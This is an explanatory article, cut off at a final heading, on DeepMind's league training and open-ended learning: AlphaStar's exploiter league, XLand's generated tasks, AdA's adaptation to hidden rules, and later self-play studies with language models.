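# DeepMind's league training and open-endedness work as a route to general AI

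## Background: training problems that change as the agent learns

League training and open-ended learning train artificial agents on problems that change as the agents learn. In most machine learning, researchers choose a fixed dataset or game, and the system improves on it until there is little left to gain. Between 2019 and 2024, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published four works based on the idea that an agent keeps improving if its opponents or tasks keep changing. They hoped that such training would lead to agents with general abilities, whereas earlier game-playing agents had mastered one game at a time.

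*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) described AlphaStar, an agent for the video game StarCraft II that trained in a "league", a population of agents that play against one another. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) replaced the single game with XLand, a simulated 3D world that can produce a vast number of games. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added rules to XLand that the agent has to find out for itself, and trained the Adaptive Agent (AdA) there. In the position paper *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued that any artificial superhuman intelligence (ASI), meaning AI that does a wide range of tasks at a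 level no human can match, must be able to keep making new discoveries.

The four works also share authors. Max Jaderberg, Wojciech Czarnecki, Michaël Mathieu and Valentin Dalibard worked on both AlphaStar and XLand. Jakob Bauer, Jakub Sygnowski and Nathalie Bradley-Schmieg worked on both XLand and AdA. Edward Hughes, Jack Parker-Holder, Feryal Behbahani and Tim Rocktäschel worked on both AdA and the 2024 paper, and Tom Schaul worked on both AlphaStar and the 2024 paper. No one is credited on more than two of the four, so the series looks more like a line of research within one laboratory than the plan of a single team.

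### Reinforcement learning and self-play

The three agents in this series learn by reinforcement learning (RL). Each agent chooses actions according to a rule called its policy. Here the policy is a neural network that takes in what the agent has observed so far and outputs a probability for each available action. Some actions earn reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights to make the actions that earned more reward more probable.

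In a competitive game the reward depends on the opponent, and somebody has to choose one. A weak opponent is a poor teacher. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, a DeepMind paper that Czarnecki and Jaderberg co-wrote, explain why with the Elo rating system from chess. Elo models the chance that player v beats player w as

P(v beats w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w)))),

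where f is a player's rating and α is a positive constant. The learning signal is the slope of this curve: how much a small gain in rating raises the chance of winning. That slope is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the current chance of winning. Against an equal, p is 0.5 and the product is 0.25. Against an opponent whom the agent beats 99 times in 100, the product is about 0.01, so the signal is some 25 times weaker.

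Self-play removes the difficulty by training an agent against current copies of itself, so the opponent is always exactly as strong as the learner. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) recounts that IBM researchers used self-play in 1992 for TD-Gammon, a backgammon program. DeepMind later used it for Go and chess.

Self-play, however, assumes that if each new version beats the previous one, it also beats all earlier versions. This holds in a transitive game, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as one where, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard counterexample. If the first version of an agent always plays rock, the second plays paper, the best answer to rock. The third plays scissors and the fourth plays rock again. Each version always beats the one before it, but from the third version on, each always loses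 to the version two before it. Comparing only neighbouring versions would show steady progress. DeepMind describes this fault as forgetting, meaning that the agent loses the ability to beat strategies it used to beat.

Real games mix the two cases. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss splits into a transitive part, where skill accumulates, and a cyclic part, where every win against some opponents comes with losses against others. Cycles often arise when players move simultaneously or hide information from each other, as in poker and StarCraft.

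### Fictitious self-play

The usual remedy comes from fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951. Each player chooses the best response to the average of everything the opponent has played so far, not just to the opponent's latest move. In fictitious self-play (FSP), a learning agent does this by training against a uniform mixture of all its earlier versions. Johannes Heinrich, Marc Lanctot and David Silver introduced FSP in 2015, using reinforcement learning to approximate the best response instead of calculating it exactly. The approximation is acceptable because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) notes, a version of fictitious play that tolerates approximate responses has similar guarantees to the original.

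The effect can be worked out by hand for rock-paper-scissors. A win counts 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The player starts with rock, then always plays the best response to the mix of its own past moves, breaking ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. The last column shows how much the player would lose per game, on average, if it drew its moves at random from that mix against an opponent who knew the mix.

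| Rounds | Move | Rock / paper / scissors so far | Loss to the best counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 100% / 0% / 0% | 1.00 |
| 2–4 | paper | 25% / 75% / 0% | 0.50 |
| 5–9 | scissors | 11% / 33% / 56% | 0.22 |
| 10–16 | rock | 50% / 19% / 31% | 0.19 |
| 17–25 | paper | 32% / 48% / 20% | 0.16 |
| 26–36 | scissors | 22% / 33% / 44% | 0.11 |
| 37–49 | rock | 43% / 24% / 33% | 0.10 |

The moves still come round in the same order, and the agent repeats each one for longer than the one before. The mixture drifts towards one third of each move, which is the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (Cloud, Wang and Kerr, 2022) plots the same process as a path that circles the equilibrium and slowly spirals in. FSP therefore weakens the cycle but doesn't end it. Only the mixture of versions becomes hard to beat, because the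 newest version still plays a single move, and an opponent who knows that move wins every game.

Damping is also slow. In the table, halving the loss takes four times as many rounds, from round 9 to round 36. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play always reaches equilibrium in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, but her proof guarantees only a very slow rate. Cloud and colleagues take from it a bound under which the error after t rounds shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)), where m and n are the numbers of strategies available to each player. With 100 strategies each, the exponent is −1/198, and halving the bound takes 2^198 times as many rounds. This is a worst case, and the rock-paper-scissors example converges much faster than its bound. Still, *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) also identifies speed as the method's main problem, since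 the number of rounds it needs can grow exponentially. StarCraft has vastly more than 100 strategies, and AlphaStar's league extends FSP by weighting the mixture of opponents unevenly.

### Autocurricula and open-endedness

Machine-learning researchers call a planned sequence of training problems a curriculum. In self-play, each improvement in one player sets the next problem for the other, so nobody has to plan the sequence. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues named this an autocurriculum in their 2019 DeepMind manifesto, *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. Edward Hughes later worked on AdA and the 2024 position paper.

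The manifesto opens with a thought experiment in which a single player places black stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge, and a learner that finds it has nothing more to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns the exercise into Go, which people have studied for millennia. Learners that adapt to one another create new problems for each other, but a lone learner can go further only if researchers keep building new environments for it. Leibo and colleagues call this bottleneck the "problem problem".

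Cooperation, like rivalry, can create new problems as agents learn. A village that shares a pasture needs a rule against overgrazing, then somebody to enforce the rule, and then a way to share the burden of enforcement. Each solution creates the next problem. From cases like this, Leibo and colleagues hypothesize that social interaction could keep driving innovation indefinitely, as they believe it did in human evolution and culture.

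The autocurricula manifesto claims only that interaction "sometimes" keeps producing new problems, and only under certain conditions. Rock-paper-scissors is itself an autocurriculum, but it sets the same three problems forever. The manifesto argues that self-play in Go and chess does keep producing novelty, although it also cites tests that found cycles between versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and an older program named Zen. It asks whether autocurricula will generate enough diversity and answers "Perhaps not". It suggests that humans overcame this problem because a long cultural memory kept old solutions from disappearing. The store of past versions in fictitious self-play (FSP) is a similar kind of memory, though it is small and confined to one game.

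An autocurriculum can also come from generated tasks. A program produces many tasks and gives the agent those that are "neither too hard nor too easy" for its current ability, in the words of DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021). An agent learns little from a task that it always solves or never solves, much as it learns little from a mismatched opponent. The term "autocurriculum" originally covered only learners that adapt to each other, but later work, including AdA, extended it to tasks. Changing the co-players (the other agents in a task, whether rivals or partners) requires no design work but leaves the rules of the game unchanged. Bauer and colleagues observe that earlier work of this kind mostly stayed in one environment or drew its tasks at random. A task generator can vary the game itself, but someone must first build the space of tasks it draws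 from.

The case for generating problems predates all four works. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, called it a neglected grand challenge for computer science to write a program that keeps inventing new things, as evolution has for billions of years. Existing programs stopped producing anything new within days. One of them, novelty search, favours any candidate that behaves differently from its predecessors. It evolved two-legged robots that could walk, but there are only so many interesting ways to walk. Stanley and colleagues argued that such programs lacked a way to create new problems along with new solutions. Trees, for example, were one solution to the problem of survival, and their existence made giraffes possible as another.

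Stanley and colleagues thought open-endedness might be a path to AI, perhaps even a precondition for it, because evolution is open-ended and produced human intelligence. This single precedent shows that an open-ended process can produce intelligence over several billion years on a whole planet, but not whether one can do so with less time and fewer resources. They acknowledged that no program came close to evolution's open-endedness, and that researchers could not agree on how to measure success. An artificial world named Geb had passed the best-known test of open-endedness, yet people who watched such worlds saw little beyond creatures learning to chase each other or grow faster. Hughes and colleagues later proposed a formal definition of open-endedness to settle the disagreement.

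### Four widths of generality

"General" can mean several things in this literature, and the differences matter for judging what each method achieved. A useful measure is how far the test departs from the training. Four widths cover the cases:

1. New opponents in one game. The rules and the goal stay as they were in training, and the agent meets players whom it has never faced.
2. New games in one simulator. The controls and the physics stay the same, but the goal is new. The agent receives a description of the goal and has to work out how to reach it. Researchers test this with held-out tasks, which they keep out of training, and call success at the first attempt zero-shot generalisation.
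3. New rules that the agent must discover by trial, still in one simulator. Knowing the goal no longer suffices, because the agent does not know, for instance, what will happen when two objects touch. The measure here is few-shot adaptation: improvement over a few attempts, with no change to the network's weights.
4. New domains outside any simulator that researchers built for the training, such as scientific research.

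Stooke and colleagues distinguish between the first two widths, handling new opponents and handling new goals. Agents before XLand could be robust to unfamiliar opponents, including top professionals, and still fail catastrophically when the goal changed. An agent's width is therefore separate from its strength. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, reached superhuman level in all three games but had to train on each from scratch, so it has only the first width.

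The step from the third width to the fourth is probably the largest. Up to the third, the same designers build the training world and the test, and the two share their objects, controls and physics. At the fourth, the test may share none of these with the training world. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this limit for self-play in games, which they say cannot by itself produce new science or technology that combines insights from distant fields.

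We also can't tell where an agent's abilities came from by looking at how broad they are. Possible sources include competition, generated tasks and human data, since an agent may start by imitating records of human play, or a system may build on a model trained on human text. To credit any one of these sources, we need to know how the agent performs without it.

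## How AlphaStar's league trained agents against their own weaknesses

StarCraft II is a real-time war game for two players. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy all the opponent's buildings to win. A game takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions, with about 10^26 possible choices at each step. Players see an enemy unit only while one of their own units has it in view. Every kind of army has a counter, so strategies tend to cycle. DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play did not produce strong agents for this game.

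### Imitating human players

AlphaStar's training began with imitation. Vinyals and colleagues trained one network per race to predict what human players did in 971,000 recorded games, all from the top 22% of players. They then refined the networks on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players.

AlphaStar's agents started from human play because random exploration fails in StarCraft. Suppose an agent has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will handle them badly at first and lose more often, so reinforcement learning will push it back to ground units. It is very unlikely to stumble on the thousands of correct steps needed to win with aircraft. A network trained to imitate humans can already use both kinds of unit.

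Human data also guided the RL stage in two ways. The first was distillation, which trains one network to imitate the outputs of another. Each agent received a penalty when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network. The second was a summary of a human player's strategy, which Vinyals and colleagues call z. It lists the first 20 units and buildings the player made, and everything else the player built during the game. In some of their training games, the main agents received a randomly chosen z and earned extra reward for following it. When they later played against humans, they chose their own strategies.

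### Main agents and exploiters

The league had 12 learning agents, which all started as copies of the imitation networks. From time to time the training program froze a copy of an agent and added it to the league as a permanent opponent, or "player". After 44 days the league held almost 900 players.

Only three of the 12 agents, one per race, aimed to beat everyone. The other nine were exploiters, which looked for weaknesses. DeepMind compares them to a friend who helps someone practise and only needs to expose that person's flaws, not beat every player in the world.

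| Agents | Opponents | When a copy joins the league | Reset to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 main agents | Current main agents (35% of games); all past players (50%); past main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| 3 main exploiters | Current main agents, plus past versions of them while the exploiter wins less than 20% of the time | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Each time a copy joins |
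| 6 league exploiters | All past players | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% chance each time a copy joins |

If a main exploiter discovers an early attack that the main agents cannot stop, the main agents keep losing to it until they learn a defence. A frozen copy of the exploiter stays in the league, so the main agents risk losing to the attack again if they forget that defence. Meanwhile, the exploiter is reset to the imitation network and may find a different attack. League exploiters search more widely, for strategies that no player in the league can beat. Main exploiters never target league exploiters, so these strategies can have serious weaknesses.

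*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Chinese company Tencent that rebuilt the method on a smaller scale, estimates that AlphaStar's main exploiters had about a day between resets and its league exploiters had about two days on average.

### Choosing opponents by win rate

Fictitious self-play draws past versions with equal probability, which wastes many games on opponents that the agent beats nearly every time. AlphaStar's league used prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP) instead. If x is the agent's current chance of beating opponent B, then B's share of the games is

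share of B = f(x for B) / (sum of f(x) over all candidate opponents).

The default weighting, f(x) = (1 − x)^p, favours the hardest opponents, and does so more strongly as p increases. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents of about the agent's own strength, and is the same product that measures the learning signal under the Elo model. Main exploiters and struggling main agents used this alternative. With three candidate opponents and p = 2, the shares are as follows.

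| Chance of beating the opponent | Equal shares | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 76% | 21% |

The difference matters more in a large league. Suppose an agent has 100 past players to train against and beats 99 of them with probability 0.9, but beats the other, an exploiter, with probability 0.1. Under equal shares, the exploiter appears in only 1% of games, so ignoring it barely lowers the agent's average result. Under (1 − x)², it appears in 45% of games. Vinyals and colleagues describe this weighting as approximately maximising the agent's result against its hardest opponent, whereas fictitious self-play maximises its average result.

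### Results against human players

Vinyals and colleagues entered AlphaStar anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official server, which chose the opponents and maps. AlphaStar saw the game through a camera view like a human player's and could take at most 22 actions every five seconds. The final agents won 61 of 90 games. They reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races, and placed above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. The networks trained only by imitation had placed above 84% of players.

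Tests inside the league suggest that the main agents also became harder to exploit. Main exploiters did worse against them as training went on, and the main agents beat a growing share of 17 test agents, which Vinyals and colleagues had trained separately to follow particular human strategies, such as an early rush.

### What each ingredient contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time in a simplified setup with one map, only Protoss-against-Protoss games, and 10 billion steps per run. Each run was long enough to produce five frozen copies of a main agent, whereas Han and colleagues estimate that the full run produced about 86 copies of each main agent. The ratings below are Elo scores, where a program that never acts scores 0.

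| Agent | Elo |
|---|---|
| RL without human data | 149 |
| The game's built-in "very easy" bot | 418 |
| The game's built-in "elite" bot | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with distillation | 1,400 |
| The same, with the strategy summary z | 1,540 |
| The same, with main exploiters | 1,693 |
| The same, with league exploiters | 1,824 |

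Human data made by far the largest difference. Without it, the agent ended up weaker than the game's very easy bot. Starting from imitation was not enough, since RL then added only 84 points. Most of the further gain came from keeping the agent close to human play throughout training. A longer run without human data might have done better, but in this test the agent learned little from competition alone.

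Exploiters added another 284 points. Part of that gain may come from the extra training games, since each exploiter is one more learning agent. Han and colleagues conjecture that the main agent could do about as well without league exploiters if it played the same number of additional games against its own past versions, but they did not test this.

Self-play made the agents learn quickly, and games against past versions kept them from forgetting. Plain self-play reached 1,519 Elo, close to the 1,540 of the half-and-half mixture of self-play and PFSP, but its win rate against its toughest past version averaged only 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture. Fictitious self-play averaged 69% on the same measure but reached only 1,143 Elo.

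### How far the method generalises

AlphaStar's generality is limited to handling new opponents in one game. Each race needed its own network, and the tests covered four maps. Vinyals and colleagues note that the Battle.net games did not directly measure whether people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. Its opponents did not know whom they were facing, so they had little chance to study its habits. In the published games, Han and colleagues later found one that AlphaStar lost after ignoring a worker unit that the human player had hidden near its base. They also found that it built almost only the same four kinds of unit in Zerg-against-Zerg games.

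Vinyals and colleagues write that exploiters and PFSP can apply to "any multiplayer domain". They also acknowledge that imitation works only where many human demonstrations exist, and that they needed knowledge of StarCraft to design z. The league may run in any multiplayer game, but the agent did so badly without human data that AlphaStar's results give no reason to expect strong play in a complex game that lacks a large collection of recorded human play.

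*TStarBot-X* shows how much the league also depended on scale. Han and colleagues trained on one race and one map, and AlphaStar's league processed training data about 50 times faster than theirs. When they copied AlphaStar's setup with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, the whole league came to rely on five kinds of unit within five days. An earlier 20-day run with a different network had much the same result. With shorter training periods, exploiters that restarted from the imitation network could not catch up with the main agent.

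They addressed this largely by adding more human knowledge. They trained six additional imitation networks, each on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy, and used them as starting points for new exploiters. They let other exploiters continue from earlier ones instead of starting over, and wrote rules by hand for a few critical decisions. The league became much more varied, and the main agent lost only one game in its matches against three ranked human players. Limited computing power was probably not the only reason the league had been narrow, since Zerg-against-Zerg games may naturally reward fewer strategies, but exploiters still did not produce variety by themselves.

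Self-play can leave serious weaknesses even in a superhuman Go program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, an open-source program that learned through self-play. The attacker was in effect a main exploiter, but it was trained after KataGo's own training had ended. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat it. Its best-known trick leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe until the attacker captures it. Human experts learned to use the same trick without a computer's help.

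Adding exploiters to training has not fixed the problem so far in Go. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trick, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring. The repeated rounds are the closest to AlphaStar's league. AlphaStar's main exploiters became less successful over time, but each had only about a day to find a weakness, so a longer attack might still have succeeded.

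### Self-play with language models

AlphaStar's network could only play StarCraft, so it could not be used to test whether competition teaches anything useful outside the game. Because language models can play a game and then answer mathematics questions, several groups have used them to test whether self-play improves reasoning in general. Most of these groups use plain self-play, with no exploiters or store of past versions, so their results are evidence about competition more than about leagues.

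In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a language model play both sides of three text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (which uses three cards) and a negotiation over resources. The model writes out its reasoning before each move and receives 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The training algorithm subtracts from this reward the average result for that game and side, so the first player in tic-tac-toe, for example, gets no credit for the advantage of moving first. Without this correction, the model soon stopped writing out any reasoning.

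After self-play training, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had not been trained to follow instructions, rose from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. None of the training games contained such questions. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model reached 39.7%, so more than half of the gain was available without self-play. Models that had already been trained further gained much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points, and a model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.4. Self-play may therefore have mostly drawn out abilities that the base models already had.

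Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to opponents that improve along with the model. As evidence, they cite runs in which they trained other copies against fixed opponents. Training collapsed against random opponents. Against a fixed Gemini model, the win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but reasoning scores improved less than under self-play.

*STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) later reran SPIRAL's published code on the same base model and found a smaller effect. The average gain on the same eight tests was about 4.4 points, compared with the original 10.5, and half of it came from a single mathematics test. Scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition did not change, and scores on AMC 2023 fell from 50% to 45%, though both results are noisy because each competition has only a few dozen questions. Feng and colleagues were also promoting their own method, in which GPT-4 grades how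 well the reasoning in each game would carry over to other subjects. That method gained about 10 points, but its training signal came partly from a model trained on human text, not only from winning.

Competition may not be the important part of self-play either. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu et al., 2025) trained Qwen3-4B, which already had training in reasoning, on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. Training on all three games raised its average on seven reasoning tests from 60.7% to 62.8%. Training on Hanabi alone raised it to 62.1%, compared with 63.5% for tic-tac-toe alone and 61.4% for poker alone. The three-game model's gains were larger, at 3.0 to 3.5 points, when several copies worked together or debated. Changing opponents did matter for performance in the games, since a model trained against a fixed poker opponent scored zero in every other game.

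Other results are harder to interpret. In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026), competition between several models on mathematics problems raised scores on two programming tests by 18 and 33 percentage points, but the mathematics score rose only from 86.3% to 86.5%. The same training on programming problems did not improve programming. The training may have changed how the models presented their answers more than how well they reasoned. According to *SPADE* (2026), progress also levelled off after a few rounds in R-Zero, a system in which one copy of a model writes problems for another to solve.

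Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate the causes most clearly in *GameSmith*. They had a language model write 26 new two-player games, checked the code automatically, and added the three games from SPIRAL. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then played these games against itself. Smaller models learned to imitate its play, then trained by self-play. The table gives their average scores on 13 reasoning tests.

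| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1% | 47.9% | 48.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 65.1% | 65.4% |

Imitation accounts for most of the improvement in every case, and self-play adds 0.3 to 2.8 points. With SPIRAL's older way of correcting for each side's advantage, self-play on the new games made two of the four models slightly worse. Self-play may have had less to add because imitation came first. But much of the benefit of imitation did not depend on games. Imitating the larger model's solutions to ordinary reasoning problems instead brought Qwen3-4B-Base to 60.8%, and for Mistral-Nemo-Instruct this worked better than the games did.

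Game variety had a clearer effect than competition. Li and colleagues kept the number of recorded games fixed and increased the number of game families (a game and its variants) from 4 to 23. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score after imitation rose from 59.1% to 63.5%, nearly twice the gain that self-play later gave the same model.

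## How XLand and AdA generated tasks for their agents

AlphaStar's agents met many opponents but played only StarCraft. The XLand agents trained on hundreds of thousands of different games, all in one simulated 3D environment. Stooke and colleagues wrote a program that generated the games and trained the agents without recordings of human play.

### What a task in XLand contains

A task combines a world, a goal for each player and the policies of the co-players. The world is a walled area of floor tiles at different heights, joined by ramps. It contains cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Up to three players take part, and each carries one of two gadgets. One gadget freezes an object for five seconds. The other removes an object or player for three seconds and then returns it to its starting position.

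The program builds goals from simple conditions, such as being near an object, holding it, seeing another player, or the opposite of any of these. A goal consists of one or more options, and each option lists conditions that must all be true at once. Stooke and colleagues give this example:

(hold a purple sphere AND be near a yellow sphere)
OR
(be near a yellow sphere AND see an opponent AND the opponent is not holding the yellow sphere)

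Each condition counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The reward at each step is

reward = max over options of (min over the conditions in that option).

An agent that stands near the yellow sphere while holding the purple one therefore earns 1 point per step, whatever its opponent is doing. A game lasts two minutes, or 900 steps, so no one can score more than 900. The agent sees the world in first person and knows its own goal, but not the other players' goals. It doesn't see its score, so it has to work out from the image whether it has reached the goal.

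The same format covers both rivalry and cooperation. In hide-and-seek, one player's goal is to see the other, and the other's goal is not to be seen. Players with the same goal are partners. Stooke and colleagues measure how competitive a game is by taking all the combinations of true and false conditions that reward at least one player and calculating the share that do not reward everyone. For example, if one player's goal is to hold a yellow sphere and the other's is to be near a yellow pyramid, three combinations reward at least one player and two of these reward only one, so the game scores 2/3. Hide-and-seek scores 1, and a game with a shared goal scores 0.

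With about 200 conditions available, the format allows more than 10^37 two-player games. This number overstates their variety, since many differ by only one condition, but there are still too many games for an agent to memorise.

### How XLand chose what to train on

XLand tested each candidate task before using it, to reject those that were too easy or too hard. The agent and a control policy that acted at random each played the task ten times. The task went into training only if the agent rarely scored highly but usually beat the random policy, and the random policy did badly. Stooke and colleagues give example settings that would require the agent to beat the random policy by more than 2 points in all ten attempts and never score above 450.

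The best settings for this filter change as agents improve. Stooke and colleagues trained a population of agents, each with its own filter settings, and periodically compared them on a separate set of tasks. When one agent clearly outperformed another, they replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and slightly altered the copy's settings.

DeepMind repeated the whole process for five generations. Each new generation learned first by distillation from the previous generation's best agent, then by RL. That best agent also joined the pool of co-players, much as AlphaStar's league kept frozen copies of its agents.

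In the first two generations, an agent earned a point for reaching its goal, then for undoing it, then for reaching it again. Under the ordinary reward, an agent that is already scoring risks losing points whenever it moves something, which discourages it from exploring. Alternating the goal made agents much more willing to handle objects, but it did not teach them to hold on to a good position, which the later generations learned from the ordinary reward.

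### What the XLand agent could do

Scores in different games are hard to compare, because a perfect player might earn 800 points in one and 50 in another. Stooke and colleagues therefore divided each score by the best result that a mixture of previously trained agents could achieve in the same game. They reported percentiles of these results up to the median, rather than an average, which could have hidden complete failure in a small group of games. A 10th-percentile score of 82% means that the agent reached at least 82% of the reference result in 90% of the games.

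The test set had 1,678 combinations of world and game, each with seven different co-players. All the games were held-out tasks.

| Test result | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward | 91% | 95% |
| 10th-percentile score | 23% | 82% |
| Median score | 79% | 112% |

Stooke and colleagues concluded that humans could not solve the tasks in which the final agent never scored. Most of these required the agent to make an opponent pick up an object or stand on a particular floor. The agent therefore scored in every test task that a person could solve, which is the paper's best-known result. This is an easy standard to meet, however, because one rewarded step out of 900 is enough. The percentile scores are more demanding, but they compare the agent with other agents from the same project, not with people or perfect play.

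A set of 42 hand-written tasks measures absolute skill better. The final agent averaged 585 points, which is at least 65% of what a perfect player could earn. In one task it had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp, although every training world had ramps where they were needed. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place and walked up it. This may have been tool use, but Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may simply throw things when it doesn't know what to do. It failed at tasks that required several ramps. In worlds with a chasm it fell in and could not get out, probably because no training world had contained a trap.

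The agent could also learn some of these tasks quickly with further training. Stooke and colleagues fine-tuned it on individual hand-written tasks for 100 million steps, or about 30 minutes. Its average score rose from 39% to 77% of the 900-point maximum, while agents trained from scratch for the same time reached 9%. In one task, the agent had to get a co-player onto a target floor by having it follow. The agent failed this task completely before fine-tuning and succeeded consistently afterwards. The comparison shows that earlier training transfers to new games, but not that the method saves computation overall, because the general agent had already trained for billions of steps.

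### Task selection and competition in XLand

Task selection mattered more than any other part of the method that Stooke and colleagues tested. They removed or replaced parts of a setup that resembled the third generation and measured the 10th-percentile score after 20 billion steps. Without the filter, the score fell by about 65%. Without population training, it fell by about 20%, and replacing the specialised network that weighs up each option in a goal lowered it by roughly another 30%. In the early generations, agents without the filter or the alternating reward learned nothing useful.

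Competition's contribution is much less clear. As training went on, the filter selected more competitive games and stronger co-players, and the final agent scored highest, relative to the reference agents, in competitive games. When Stooke and colleagues matched 13 versions of the agent against one another at hide-and-seek, later versions also played steadily better, although the agent had never trained on that game or against those versions. Rivals may have helped it learn these skills, but so may the large variety of goals. Stooke and colleagues did not train a comparison agent without rivals, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

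### AdA and rules that the agent has to discover

The XLand agent always had full information about how its world worked. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* removed that advantage by adding what Bauer and colleagues call production rules. Each rule has a condition, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube, and a list of new objects. When the condition becomes true, the new objects replace the ones it names. The task can hide an entire rule from the player, or only its objects or relation.

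In the hand-written task "Wrong Pair Disappears", the player has to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. Of the two hidden rules, one creates the cube when the right objects are brought together, and the other destroys objects the player needs when a different combination is. A player who triggers the second rule can't finish the task until the world resets.

AdA gets several attempts, or trials, of 10 to 40 seconds each. The world resets between trials, but AdA keeps its memory. Its network weights stay fixed throughout. In the first trial or two, it tries different combinations and either finds the cube or reaches a dead end. In later trials, it goes to the right objects sooner and takes a shorter route. Given eight trials, it does nearly as well on the last one as a copy that had trained on the hand-written tasks. Unlike the XLand agent, AdA sees the reward from its previous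 step, so it can tell which experiments worked.

AdA learned to use its memory this way because its training tasks also came with one to six trials. A network earned more reward if it used what happened in early trials to do better in later ones. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning, or learning how to learn. Networks that could access individual past moments adapted, but a standard recurrent network, which compresses the past into a fixed set of numbers, did not.

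### Choosing tasks by estimated regret

Bauer and colleagues tested an extended version of XLand's filter, but a method called prioritised level replay worked better. It looks for tasks on which the agent has high regret, meaning a large gap between its score and the best possible score. Nobody knows the best possible score for a newly generated task, so the method uses the agent's prediction errors as an estimate. At each step the error is

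error = | r + γ v(next) − v(now) |,

where r is the reward just received, v is the agent's prediction of its future reward, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. If the agent expects 100 more points, receives nothing and then expects only 60, the error is about 40. A large error suggests that the agent doesn't yet understand the task. It is only a rough guide to regret, since errors also tend to grow when an agent earns more reward.

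Prioritised level replay keeps an archive of the 1,000 tasks with the largest average errors. One time in five, it draws a task from the archive for training. Otherwise it tests a new random task, which enters the archive if its error is larger than the smallest one there. The error is measured only on the last trial, because surprises in early trials are a normal part of exploring. Both prioritised level replay and the filter did far better than random selection, and prioritised level replay had the larger advantage when agents had many trials.

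### Learning from a smaller teacher

AdA began by imitating a smaller agent, its teacher, which had learned from scratch by RL for a week. The teacher's main memory network had 23 million parameters (adjustable weights). During its first 4 billion training steps, AdA chose its own actions while the training program also pushed its action probabilities towards the teacher's. AdA then continued by RL alone. This distillation involved no human players, unlike AlphaStar's, which kept agents close to human play.

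Large networks depended on starting with a teacher. Without one, a network with 265 million memory parameters did much worse than one with 23 million, but with a teacher it did better. Even a student the same size as its teacher gained when Bauer and colleagues included the teacher's training in the student's total. They suspect that agents settle into poor representations early in training, and that a student can avoid this by copying a teacher that already plays well.

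The version that faced human players trained for four more weeks after its teacher was ready. Bauer and colleagues report that it was still improving when they stopped, but Hughes and colleagues later wrote that AdA's progress levelled off after about a month.

### The comparison with human players

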